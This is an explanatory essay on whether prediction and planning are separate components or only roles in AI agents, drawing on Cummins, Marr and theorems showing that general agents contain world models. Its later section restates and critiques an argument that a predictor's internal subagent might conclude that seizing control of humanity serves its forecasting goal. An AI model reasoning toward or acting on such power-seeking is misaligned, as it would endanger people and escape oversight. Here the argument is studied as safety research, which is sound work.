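# Predictor and planner as functional roles rather than separable parts of an AI system

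## What are a predictor and a planner, and what does it mean to call them roles?

In artificial intelligence, an *agent* is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. Chess programs, warehouse robots, and language models with control of a computer are all agents. One common description divides an agent's work in two. A *predictor* works out what would happen after each action the agent could take, and a *planner* chooses an action based on those consequences. Older chess programs fit this description well. One routine works out the position each move leads to, another searches those positions for a sequence of moves that ends in a win, and a programmer can point to the code for each.

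A trained neural network has no such code. It consists of a very large set of numbers adjusted by training, and nobody assigned some of them to predicting and the rest to choosing. Yet such networks also play chess well. On one view, the predictor and the planner are jobs that need not correspond to separate components. Any agent that acts well does both jobs, but this leaves open whether different parts of it do them.

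### The terms

An agent chooses each action according to its *policy*, the rule that maps what it has observed, and its goal if someone has given it one, to its next action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the policy as π(a | h, g), the probability of action a given the history h and the task g. A policy is defined only by its inputs and outputs, so the agent may choose its actions by long deliberation or with a lookup table.

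A *world model* estimates the probability of each next state, given the current state and any action, including actions the agent would never take. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses the term this way and requires a bound on how far the estimates are from the true probabilities. Zhu uses the term more broadly, for any learned representation of an environment that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. By that definition almost every working agent has a world model, so the question of whether competence requires one is much less interesting.

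Researchers call an agent *model-based* if it consults an explicit world model when choosing actions. A *model-free* agent chooses without one, using a learned policy or a learned estimate of how valuable each situation is. These labels describe how engineers built the agent and don't specify what it learned in training.

A *goal* is the standard by which the planner ranks consequences. It can be as simple as a set of states to reach within a time limit. Richens and colleagues combine these simple goals into larger ones, either in sequence or as alternatives. For example, their maintenance robot succeeds if it either carries out every step of a repair or finds an engineer and raises the alarm. Where numbers are needed, the goal is a utility function U, which assigns a value to each outcome, or a reward function, which assigns a value to each step.

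With these pieces the textbook rule for choosing well is short. Choose the action a that maximises

Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes that could follow. This is the *expected-utility rule*. For an agent that acts many times, Zhu gives a version with whole policies in place of single actions: find the policy with the highest expected total reward, averaged over the environments and tasks that the agent may meet.

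The formula has three ingredients, but the usual split names only two. The predictor supplies the probabilities P, and the planner multiplies, adds and compares. U, the goal, belongs to neither role, but talk of "the planner" tends to include it without naming it. Two planners can search equally well and still choose differently because they rank outcomes by different standards. Richens and colleagues arrange policy, world model and goal in a triangle. Planning produces a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer an agent's goal from its policy and a world model. The theorem that Richens and colleagues prove completes the triangle by deriving a world model from a policy and a goal.

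### One choice, three mechanisms

Suppose that on a grey morning rain and dry weather are equally likely, and that a commuter values the four possible outcomes like this:

| | Rain | Dry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the umbrella | 8 | 4 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 |

Taking the umbrella has an expected value of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6, and leaving it has an expected value of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the commuter should take it. On a clear morning, with a one in ten chance of rain, the expected values are 4.4 for taking it and 9 for leaving it, so the commuter should leave it at home.

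A spreadsheet can produce these choices by explicit calculation. It holds the chance of rain for each kind of sky, the four utilities, and a formula that compares the totals. A note on the front door that reads "grey, take it; clear, leave it" can also produce them. So can a small neural network that maps a photograph of the sky to "take" or "leave", once it has trained on a few hundred mornings labelled with the spreadsheet's choices. This training, which adjusts the network to make the demonstrated actions more probable, is called behaviour cloning. If the training has worked, nobody could tell the spreadsheet, the note and the network apart by their recommendations on grey and clear mornings.

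The differences appear when something has to change. Say the climate shifts, and rain now follows only a quarter of grey mornings. Someone edits one probability in the spreadsheet, the totals for a grey morning become 5 for taking and 7.5 for leaving, and the recommendation flips. Or say the climate stays as it was, but the commuter stops minding wet clothes so much, and going without an umbrella in the rain is now worth 4 instead of 0. Someone edits one utility, the totals become 6 and 7, and again the recommendation flips. The note needs the same correction in both cases, which is to cross out "take" beside "grey". A change in the facts and a change in what the commuter wants land on the same word, because the note has no separate place for either. (An observer who tries to work back from choices to beliefs and wants runs into the same trouble.)

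The column of probabilities in the spreadsheet is a *separable part*, or module, because one can change it while the rest stays fixed, and the whole then behaves as expected. The note has no such part. The network might have one, if training produced something inside it that tracks the chance of rain and something else that tracks how bad it would be to get soaked. Its choices on ordinary mornings are not enough to tell whether it does.

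Still, both roles have shaped all three. The note gives good advice only as long as it fits both the local weather and the commuter's tastes.

An obvious objection is that the note doesn't predict anything, because whoever wrote it made the prediction and the note only stores the answer. This is fair, and answering it requires a more careful account of what it means for something to have a function.

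### Roles without parts

According to the philosopher Robert Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, a thing has a function only relative to an explanation of something that a larger system can do. The heart functions as a pump because its capacity to pump helps explain how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and waste. The heart also makes a noise, but the noise plays no part in that explanation. Craver, in *Role functions, mechanisms, and hierarchy*, calls these *role functions* and says the analysis captures one important sense of "function" in biology and elsewhere. Surgeons have fitted artificial pumps into living circulatory systems to take over the heart's role.

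On this account, whether the complaint about the note holds depends on which system one has in mind. The note alone doesn't work out what would follow from leaving the umbrella at home, but the larger system of commuter and note does, over a season in which the commuter watches the weather and rewrites the note. The same question about where to draw the system's boundary arises for a trained network, because much of the work of predicting consequences may have happened during training.

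Roles and parts often coincide in things that people design. On an assembly line, each station has one task, and Cummins explains the line's capacity to make the product in terms of those tasks and their order. Engineers like this arrangement because it makes faults easy to find and repair. But when a cook follows a recipe, the whole cook does the stirring, measuring and pouring. In a later paper, *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, Cummins uses his own capacity to multiply 27 by 32 as an example. It breaks down into capacities to multiply 2 by 7, to add 5 and 1, and so on, and as far as anyone knows none of these belongs to a component of him. He concludes that an analysis of a capacity puts only "very indirect constraints on componential analysis".

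Cummins also discusses everyday psychology, which explains what people do by their beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs serve as premises, desires set goals, and intentions are adopted plans, so the scheme is close to that of predictor, goal and planner. Cummins grants that it is astonishingly powerful but warns that it may describe *a* way to achieve some effect without describing *the* way the brain achieves it. To describe the brain's way, the analysis has to end in simple capacities that the structure of the actual system explains. Similarly, if an AI system's choices fit the expected-utility rule, that is evidence that the system predicts and plans, but only weak evidence about how it does so.

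Behaviour can still give some information about how a system produces its outputs. Cummins compares two machines that multiply, one by the method taught at school and the other by repeated addition. Both give the right answers, but the adding machine takes twice as long to multiply a number by 24 as by 12, while the school method's time depends roughly on the number of digits. Side effects such as timing can therefore distinguish two mechanisms that agree on every answer, though a third machine could in principle delay its outputs to imitate the adder.

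The neuroscientist David Marr drew a related distinction in his work on vision, arguing in *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982) that understanding any information-processing device requires describing it at three levels. The top level is what the device computes and why. The middle level is how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the algorithm that turns one into the other. The bottom level is the physical machinery. In Marr's example, a cash register adds, and should add, because the bill should not change if the goods are reordered or divided into two piles, and a purchase followed by a refund should cost nothing. None of this depends on whether the register uses binary or decimal numbers, or wires or cogs. Marr also reports that two programmers built a working tic-tac-toe machine out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set.

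The expected-utility rule belongs at Marr's top level. The spreadsheet and the note produce the same choices by different algorithms, and a clerk with a pencil could run the spreadsheet's algorithm on different hardware. Marr stresses that the three levels are only loosely coupled, so knowing one leaves many possibilities open at the others. He adds that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. If the commuter sees a yellow sky, with a three in ten chance of rain, the spreadsheet needs only one new number, and its scores then favour leaving the umbrella at home, by 7 to 5.2. The note has no line for yellow, and the network's output depends on what training happened to build. The inner arrangement therefore makes no difference to the choices on which all three agree, but it can make a great difference to other choices.

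### Prediction and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares define intelligence by its function in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare it to engines. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have almost nothing in common inside, but they are all engines because they turn other kinds of energy into motion. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise define intelligence as whatever does the work of prediction and *steering*, their word for what the planner does in pursuit of its goal. For example, the stock market predicts within the narrow domain of short-term share prices, and the chess program Stockfish steers within the narrow domain of the board.

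Yudkowsky and Soares mainly argue that skill affects prediction and planning differently. Predictions can be scored objectively, though finding the right scoring rule takes some care. Suppose the likelier of two outcomes occurs eight times in ten, and we pay a forecaster in proportion to the probability placed on what actually happens. An honest forecast of 80 and 20 percent earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while a forecast of 100 percent for the likelier outcome earns 0.8, so the forecaster earns more by exaggerating. (They give 0.64 for the honest forecast, which omits the second product, but exaggerating still earns more.) Paying by the logarithm of the probability removes this incentive. With natural logarithms, the honest forecast averages about −0.50, a forecast of 90 and 10 percent averages about −0.54, and a forecast of 100 percent incurs an infinite loss the first time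 it is wrong. The logarithm also gives the same total whether we treat the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one question or two. Since there is one good scoring rule and one reality to score predictions against, two minds with the same information will tend towards the same predictions as they improve.

Nothing comparable makes goals converge. Two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled, but their skill gives them no reason to want the same outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares write, "Accuracy converges; steering does not." For formal support, they cite John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's utility theorem. In their summary, anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources by its own standards or is well described by a set of probabilities and a utility function. Accuracy constrains the probabilities but not the utility function.

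Their example of inefficiency is Aesop's fox, who fails to reach some grapes and then decides they were sour anyway. His failure at steering has affected his predictions. If he later refuses to buy the same grapes at a very low price, either he wasted energy jumping for them or he is now passing up something he wants.

In its original form, the theorem takes probabilities as given, and deriving both probabilities and utilities from choices requires a later result by Leonard Savage. In either case, "well described by" refers only to the pattern of an agent's choices, not to the mechanism that produces them. Yudkowsky and Soares appear to accept this. They say that an effective mind does both kinds of work "in some sense", perhaps only implicitly, but that real AIs need not have cleanly separated modules for the two. One reason they give is that good prediction itself requires planning, for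 instance when it depends on designing an experiment.

One argument about AI risk is that a more capable AI will predict better without its goals getting any better. This argument depends only on distinguishing the two roles. Other proposals also assume that each role has its own part in the system. One is to build a predictor without a planner, and another is to find where the goal is located in a finished system and correct it. If the roles don't have their own parts, there may be no separate planner to leave out and no single place to correct the goal.

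### Two claims to test

Two claims therefore need separate testing. The first is that competence requires both roles. This would be false if an agent could succeed at many different goals while nothing in the agent or its policy contained information about what its actions lead to. Richens and colleagues have proved that this cannot happen for a certain class of agents and environments, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends their theorem.

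The other claim is that the roles need not be parts. This asks for less, since it allows that many actual systems do keep them apart. The note on the door already satisfies it, but the note handles two kinds of morning and one set of tastes, and the claim matters for agents that cope with new situations and new goals. Zhu describes how a single network might serve both. The probability of an action and the observation that follows it breaks up as

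P(action, next observation | history, task) = P(action | history, task) × P(next observation | history, action, task).

The first factor on the right is a policy, and the second is a forecast of what the action leads to. Engineers can train a separate network for each, or one network that uses the same parameters for both. The shared network shows that the two don't need separate networks, but training could still have sorted its parameters into distinct groups that do distinct work. A policy is also not the same thing as a planner. A network that has learned by imitation may compare no consequences and just output the action that a human demonstrator would probably have taken.

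## Must anything that acts competently also predict?

The claim that competent action requires prediction has a history in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970) tried to prove a version of it in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. Their *regulator* is anything that responds to a changing system to keep the outcome steady. In one of their examples, a hunter fires at a pheasant. The hunter's brain is the regulator, the bird, wind and gun are the system, and together they determine whether the shot hits. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more varied.

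Conant and Ashby's proof starts with a regulator that sometimes responds to the same state of the system in two ways, which lead to different outcomes. Moving some probability from one response to the other, in whichever direction makes the outcome probabilities more unequal, lowers the entropy of the outcomes, so this regulator isn't optimal. All of an optimal regulator's responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one without changing the outcomes. The simplest optimal regulator then has exactly one response to each state. Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to responses a model.

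This is an odd use of the word "model". If shutting a water tank's inlet valve holds the level steady whatever the pressure in the pipe, a regulator that always keeps the valve shut is optimal and as simple as possible. Its "model" of the pipe assigns the response "shut" to every pressure. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem establishes only that the regulator has a deterministic policy, which may choose the same action in every state. The entropy measure also ignores which outcome occurs, so a hunter who misses every pheasant does as well as one who hits them all. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, but call those unnecessarily complex. Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), thinks their title and summary may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper.

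*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) keeps the claim that a good regulator needs a model, but changes what counts as one. It defines an agent as regulating well if there is a set of acceptable joint states of agent and environment that the pair never leaves once inside. Whenever such a set exists, an observer can interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about which states the environment might be in, and these beliefs update consistently with sensor readings. The theorem needs very few assumptions, but it allows the model to be trivial. For the shut valve, the belief could be that the pressure might be anything. And because the observer supplies the interpretation, another observer may ascribe different beliefs to the same agent. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent carries information about what its actions lead to, which a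 predictor has to supply.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). He proposed that the world is its own best model, so an agent that can look at the world whenever it needs to has no use for an internal copy. Intelligent behaviour, he argued, can come from loops of sensing and acting. Researchers in artificial life have built many agents like this, such as small vehicles whose light sensors drive their wheels directly. Richens and colleagues grant that model-free agents able to handle a wide range of tasks have largely supported Brooks's view. Their theorem is about what such agents must have learned to handle those tasks.

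### The theorem

The environment has a finite number of states, and in each state the agent takes one of at least two actions. The probability P of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action, and it never changes over time. The agent always observes which state it is in, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal, and its policy returns exactly one action for each history.

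A simple goal, or sub-goal, can require an action as well as a state, and the agent must achieve it now, at the next step or eventually. The *depth* n of a combined goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy, where δ is the *failure rate*, a form of regret. If the best policy would achieve a goal 60 percent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 54 percent of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing else about the agent, such as how it was trained, what architecture it has or whether its preferences are consistent.

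They prove that the policy of any such agent, for n greater than 1, determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with P = 0.3 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.097 at depth 51 and 0.031 at depth 501. The bound can also be small for a poor agent if its goals are deep enough. An agent that reaches only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) on goals of depth 501 still has a bound of about 0.092.

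The bound can be too loose to show that an agent predicts rare events. If P = 0.01, the bound at depth 51 with δ = 0.1 is 0.021, about twice the probability, so an agent can meet the theorem's standard while treating the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues note that any agent with a finite horizon or a failure rate above zero may not have to learn some low-probability transitions.

They also conclude that if competence at long and varied goals brings an accurate world model with it, then training a general agent is at least as hard as learning that model. Using a model-free method doesn't avoid this difficulty. Where a domain's dynamics are too complex to learn in advance, an agent can't guarantee success at long tasks and will have to learn as it goes.

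### Reading a probability off a choice

The commuter's note illustrates the idea behind the proof. With the values in the umbrella table, taking the umbrella and leaving it at home are equally good when the chance of rain is 3/7, or about 0.43. Someone who knows those values and reads "grey, take it" can infer only that rain follows grey mornings at least 43 percent of the time. If they could change the values at will and see the new advice, each set of values would move the break-even point to a different probability, and they could find the chance of rain from where the advice flipped.

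Richens and colleagues do this by changing the agent's goal. Say a delivery robot has to push its way through a swing door that opens on 30 percent of pushes. An experimenter wants to recover that 0.3 from the robot's choices, without testing the door or looking inside the robot. She gives the robot an either-or goal:

- push now, and then, over ten visits to the door with one push each, have it open at most k times; or
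- ring the bell now, and then, over ten such visits, have it open more than k times.

The first action only commits the robot to one of the alternatives and does not affect how the door behaves later. The robot can always get back to the door and has no deadline, so the best achievable chance of success depends only on the door. The goal has depth 21 because it has one sub-goal for the first action and two for each visit. On each visit, the robot must first reach the door and push, then get the required result.

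Each alternative's chance of success comes from the binomial distribution for ten pushes.

| k | Opens at most k times | Opens more than k times | Better first action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | ring |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | ring |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | push |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | push |

The experimenter starts at k = 1 and raises k until the robot pushes first. A perfect robot switches at k = 3. The algorithm in the paper's appendix then subtracts a half and divides by the number of visits, giving an estimate of (3 − 0.5)/10 = 0.25. The proof of the general bound uses 3/10 instead, which happens to be exactly right here. Ten visits cannot determine the probability more precisely, because a perfect robot switches at k = 3 for any probability between about 0.26 and 0.35. More visits narrow that range, which is why the error shrinks as the depth grows.

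An imperfect robot with δ = 0.1 must still switch at three, because the wrong choice at k = 2 or k = 3 would reduce its chance of success by more than a third. With δ = 0.4, it could already push first at k = 2, and the estimate would drop to 0.15.

Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition function. The proof needs the agent to be competent only at this small family of either-or goals, rather than at every goal the theorem mentions.

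Such goals also take away what Brooks's agents rely on. The robot can't push the door for a while and then decide which alternative looks better, because its first action commits it. So it has to know what it needs to about the door before it acts.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount.

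None of these agents met the theorem's conditions. At every depth and every amount of training, they failed completely at some goals (δ = 1), and the theorem guarantees nothing for such agents. The method still worked, and its average error fell roughly as n^(−1/2), the same rate as the guaranteed bound, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent kept its average failure rate down to 0.04. A low average failure rate therefore seems to be enough in practice, at least in a small environment.

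Asking about longer goals reduced the error only up to a point. With goals of depth up to 50, the mean error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. At depth 600, the errors were 0.155 and 0.031. Error probably remained because the agents were model-based. Each had learned an explicit model from its experience and planned with it, so even a perfect reading of its choices would recover that model along with its mistakes.

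The experiment fairly tests the extraction method, which had access only to the agents' choices. But these agents had an explicit model from the start, so the experiment provides no evidence that an agent trained without such a model acquires one. The argument that model-free agents acquire a model relies on the theorem and on separate evidence from inside trained networks.

### Agents that look one step ahead

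The bound involves division by zero at n = 1, so Richens and colleagues prove a separate theorem for *myopic* agents, whose goals are all to reach one of a given set of states at the next step. Even an agent that is optimal for all such goals need not contain any estimate of the transition probabilities. Their proof uses a world in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice there is optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the probabilities can't be inferred from the agent's choices.

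When actions differ in their effects, an optimal myopic agent still needs the right action for each target. Its policy therefore ranks actions by how likely they are to reach the target, without containing the likelihoods themselves. This ranking is some knowledge of consequences, but much less than a world model contains.

The result also depends on what counts as a goal. In the theorem, a myopic goal depends only on which state comes next. The commuter also looks only one step ahead, but values the same weather differently with and without an umbrella, so the note on the door is enough to infer a bound on the chance of rain.

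### Randomised agents and hidden states

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never randomises and always sees the state. Santiago Cifuentes drops both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

An agent that randomises can hide what it knows. Suppose the delivery robot tosses a fair coin to choose between pushing and ringing, and then pursues the chosen alternative as well as possible. It succeeds half the time whatever the value of k, which is always at least half the best possible rate, and its choices reveal nothing about the door. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below one half. Under that condition the experimenter can look for the value of k at which pushing becomes more probable than ringing. With m visits the error is at most

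√( 2P(1 − P)L / m ) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ).

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, this gives about 0.18 at depth 51 and 0.043 at depth 501, compared with 0.097 and 0.031 for an agent that doesn't randomise. Randomising makes the estimate worse, but a competent agent still needs the information.

The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds. It holds even in a world where every state looks the same and the agent can never tell where it is. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. With no deadline, it can also wander at random after its first move and still do as well as possible. It only needs to judge, at the start, which alternative is likelier to come true. If the goals referred to the agent's observations instead, an agent in such a world could be optimal and know nothing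 about the transitions. Cifuentes also thinks that a penalty for slowness might make the result false. Even where the theorem holds, it does not explain how an agent that sees so little could have learned the probabilities.

Cifuentes shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough, whereas the ten-visit goal, written out in full, has 1,024, one for each possible order of openings and failures. For example, the robot might have to choose between having the door open on one visit and having it stay shut on s visits in a row. If P = 0.3, the door has a 0.3 chance of opening on one visit, a 0.343 chance of staying shut for three and a 0.240 chance of staying shut for four, so an optimal robot changes its choice between s = 3 and s = 4. The switch places P between about 0.276 and 0.318, using goals of depth 9 at most. For deterministic agents with a failure rate below one half, the error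 shrinks in proportion to log n / n, which is faster than 1/√n.

### Containing a model and using one

The theorem establishes that an agent's policy contains a world model in the sense that the model can be worked out from the policy. Similarly, someone with enough patience could work out the tides from the timetable of a ferry that can sail only near high water, although the timetable contains no tide table and the crew may never look at one. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that the theorem does not show how the agent uses the model, or whether the agent plans with it at all.

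An agent can contain a model of its environment and still be unable to use it for a new decision. Imagine a table that lists only the best opening move for each ten-visit goal in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With 20 possible outcomes and ten values of k, it has 20 × 5 × 20 × 10 = 20,000 entries. In each row of ten entries, the move changes at most once, at a point that reveals the probability of one transition, so anyone could compute a rough model of the whole environment from the table. With a few hundred added directions for getting from any state to any other, an agent that follows the table succeeds at all these goals. But if the agent has to choose between repairing a machine and fetching an engineer, it can't decide, because the table has no entry for that choice.

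Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model is sufficient to work out good policies for any well-defined objective, and offer this as a possible explanation of why large models show abilities that nobody trained into them. The table shows that this explanation also needs something to plan with the information in the world model, and the theorem doesn't supply that.

The extraction method may also miss some of what an agent knows. An agent that has an excellent model but plans badly will fail at many goals, and its choices may not reflect knowledge that a researcher could find by examining its internals.

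The recovered model also doesn't have to include causes. Suppose each state records two quantities, X and Y, and X causes Y within a single time step. An agent can plan perfectly for any goal using the transition probabilities alone, but those probabilities are almost always equally compatible with Y causing X. The direction of causation matters once someone changes the world's mechanisms, and Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that keeps choosing well under a wide enough range of such changes must have learned the causal structure too. An agent therefore needs to know more to handle changes in the world's mechanisms than to handle changes in its goal. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, similarly cautions that the causal theorem does not settle how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally.

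### Lookup tables and instincts

The theorem applies to a lookup table because a table is a policy like any other. If a table meets the standard of competence, an experimenter can compute the transition probabilities from it. So a table isn't an obvious counterexample to the claim that competence requires prediction, even though it predicts nothing when someone consults it.

General agents can't be built as tables because the tables would be too large. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 100 state-action pairs, and a simple goal can pick out any subset of them. With 2^100 subsets and three possible time conditions for each, there are about 10^61 sequences of two sub-goals, not counting goals that combine sequences as alternatives. Many of these are redundant or impossible, but nobody could write out a table for the rest. Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals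 grows doubly exponentially with depth. A real system that handles a wide range of goals must therefore produce its answers from something far more compact. That could be a predictor and a planner, but neither theorem proves that they are the only option.

Instincts are a better counterexample because they are small and they work. Newly hatched sea turtles find the water by crawling towards the brightest part of the horizon. This is competent behaviour on a dark beach, and the hatchlings don't need to estimate what would happen if they crawled another way. But street lights behind the beach draw them inland. Levine describes a similar failure in a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets too cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner and makes the room colder.

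The turtle and the thermostat each have one goal, and each relies on the world staying as it was. The theorem does not cover them, because it applies only to agents that succeed at many different multi-step goals. Competent action therefore does not always require prediction. Within the theorem's setting, however, an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals has a policy that contains the information a predictor would supply.

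Between these extremes, the requirement grows piece by piece because the proof treats each transition separately. A robot that handles the either-or goals for doors, but not for lifts, must contain information about how often doors open and need not contain any about lifts.

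## Must a good predictor also plan?

An agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals has a policy that contains predictive information. Conversely, anything that predicts well may have to plan, and there are three arguments for this. Accurate prediction may require experiments, which someone has to plan. A predictor with limited computing time must choose which calculations to run. And predicting what a planner will do may require reproducing its planning. People often treat these arguments as one, although each gives the predictor something different to plan.

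### Planning an experiment

Suppose a forecasting system has to say whether a blocked pipe or a worn bearing has stopped a pump. The two faults are equally likely, and the system may order one test before it answers. Listening to the pump identifies the right fault 60 percent of the time, and opening the casing does so 90 percent of the time. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, an honest forecast averages −0.69 with no test, −0.67 after listening and −0.33 after opening the casing, so the system should have the casing opened. To work this out, it has to predict what each test would reveal and rank the tests by its expected score, so it fills the planner's role even though its only task is to forecast.

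When one quantity affects another within a single time step, the observed transition probabilities rarely show which is the cause, so someone has to change one and see whether the other changes too.

But the predictor doesn't have to plan the experiment itself. Weather services release balloons at set hours, and their forecasting programs work with whatever readings come back. In its initial training, a language model learns from text that includes reports of a vast number of experiments, none of which it chose. The argument therefore shows that accurate prediction often depends on planning somewhere in a larger system that includes the scientists. The predictor itself has to plan only if the evidence it needs doesn't exist yet and nobody else will collect it.

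### Choosing what to compute

Even a predictor with all the data it needs has limited time to process them. A weather program can't simulate every cloud in detail, so something has to determine which clouds get the detail. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that this makes a powerful predictor dangerous. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, restate his argument in five steps and try to refute it. Their concern is with imitation learners, which are systems trained to do what a human would do. The steps are:

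1. To imitate people, a system predicts what they would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about where to direct attention and what to think about.
3. These decisions must serve a goal, which is to arrive at an accurate prediction.
4. The best way to achieve most goals is to gain complete control over humanity first, if possible, and then put all available resources towards the goal.
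5. Whatever directs the attention will recognise this possibility and act on it.

Cohen and Hutter dispute the last two steps. They call the "most" in step 4 sloppy, because seizing control helps mainly with long-term goals, and predicting what a person does next is a very short-term one. Their main objection is to step 5. They argue that the thing that directs attention, which they call the *subagent*, would not understand that its choices have any effect on the outside world.

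Any goal-directed agent needs beliefs about the effects of its actions, although Cohen and Hutter add that these beliefs need not sit in a dedicated subroutine. The subagent's actions are choices about what to compute next, and it could model their effects in two ways. In the paper's narrow model, Model N, a choice affects only the rest of the computation and the accuracy of the resulting prediction. In its wide model, Model M, the choice also changes the state of a physical computer on Earth, and through it anything that the computer can influence. The subagent needs detailed knowledge of the Earth to predict people, so it has that knowledge under either model, even though its choices have no effects there in Model N.

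The narrow model fits everything the subagent has seen so far. Engineers build computers so that their physical states follow the program and the details of a calculation don't affect anything outside. The subagent's earlier choices will therefore have had no visible outside effect before its computation finished. An unusual calculation might make the hardware misbehave and affect its surroundings, but until that first happened, the subagent would have no reason to look for such effects. Effects after the prediction comes out make no difference to the subagent's goal. Since the narrow model is also simpler, Cohen and Hutter expect the subagent to settle on it, by Occam's razor.

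One could object that the wide model requires nothing extra, because the subagent already knows a great deal about the Earth, which includes the computer that runs the subagent. Cohen and Hutter reply that a complete description of the Earth would include only the action the subagent in fact takes. To choose between actions, it must also know what would follow from the ones it doesn't take. So the wide model needs an additional rule for inserting each possible action into the description of the computer, and the model's physics doesn't supply one.

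Cohen and Hutter don't estimate how much complexity the rule adds. In the usual mathematical form of Occam's razor, each extra bit in a model's description halves the model's starting weight. Knowledge of the Earth adds the same number of bits to both models, so it cancels out. If the extra rule takes 20 bits, the wide model starts at odds of about a million to one against. But each time the subagent observes something that the wide model gave a probability of 90 percent and the narrow model 10 percent, the wide model's odds grow ninefold, so seven such observations put it ahead. The rebuttal therefore depends much more on there being no such observations than on how much simpler the narrow model is.

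This premise is reasonable for the predictors that Cohen and Hutter describe, which read some data, compute, and return a prediction. It fails for a predictor that uses tools. A system forecasting a company's sales might search the web, read the results, and write and run a short program before answering. If its computation lasts from the question to the answer, its choices have visible outside effects before the computation is complete, and this may happen many thousands of times in training. The premise could be kept by counting each stretch between two tool uses as a separate computation, but if training rewards the system for the accuracy of its final answer, the system still has to learn which searches lead to good answers, and so has to learn about effects outside each computation.

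Tools don't automatically make step 5 true either. The subagent might adopt a model in which queries go out and text comes back, with no servers or people involved. That model works well enough for a search engine that returns the same page every time, but less well if its queries have lasting effects, for instance if the system emails the company's sales manager, who then changes the price. The more such effects there are, the more accuracy the subagent gains by modeling its choices as affecting the Earth. Even then, it would have to conclude that taking control of humanity is a good way to forecast next quarter's sales in the time available, and the objection to step 4 applies to that conclusion.

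Step 3 is also open to doubt. A small neural network can learn by trial and error which simulations tend to improve a forecast, then choose them by pattern recognition. As with the commuter's note, most of the work of comparing consequences was done earlier, in this case during training. Such a system directs its attention well, but it may contain no subagent with beliefs about the consequences of its choices.

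### Predicting someone who plans

A neighbour has seen the commuter take an umbrella on many grey mornings and leave it at home on many clear ones, but has never seen what the commuter does on a yellow morning, when the chance of rain is three in ten. The neighbour can still predict the choice by doing the commuter's planning, which means working through the spreadsheet's calculation with the commuter's own values. The neighbour does this and predicts that the commuter will leave the umbrella at home.

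In principle, a predictor could avoid this by simulating the physics of the commuter's brain, but that would take far too much computing power. Memorising habits works until the situation changes. Inferring what a person wants and planning towards it can handle new situations with much less computing power, so training that rewards accurate predictions of people may well produce a predictor that works this way.

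How much planning a predictor needs depends on how long the person it is predicting thinks. Pattern recognition may be enough to predict an answer that takes someone a second, and perhaps a minute. It is much less likely to be enough to predict what a mathematician will write after two weeks on a hard problem. A system that predicts this correctly probably had to break the problem into parts and solve them, so it must be about as good as the mathematician at deciding what to think about, whether or not it takes the same steps.

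Sceptics point out that statistics and machine learning produced steadily better models of the world for decades without those models showing any tendency to plan. That record is a good reason to doubt that prediction in general requires much planning. It is weaker evidence about predicting people over long periods, because it comes from modelling things like clouds and handwriting, which, unlike people, don't plan.

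Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has accepted most of the argument that predicting intelligent agents requires something that plans. He disagrees with those who infer that safety researchers must first develop a better theory of decision-making. A predictor can learn to plan without anyone building in the ability, much as it can learn to forecast the weather. Researchers who debated this came to agree, but they still disputed whether people need to understand planning to make such a predictor safe.

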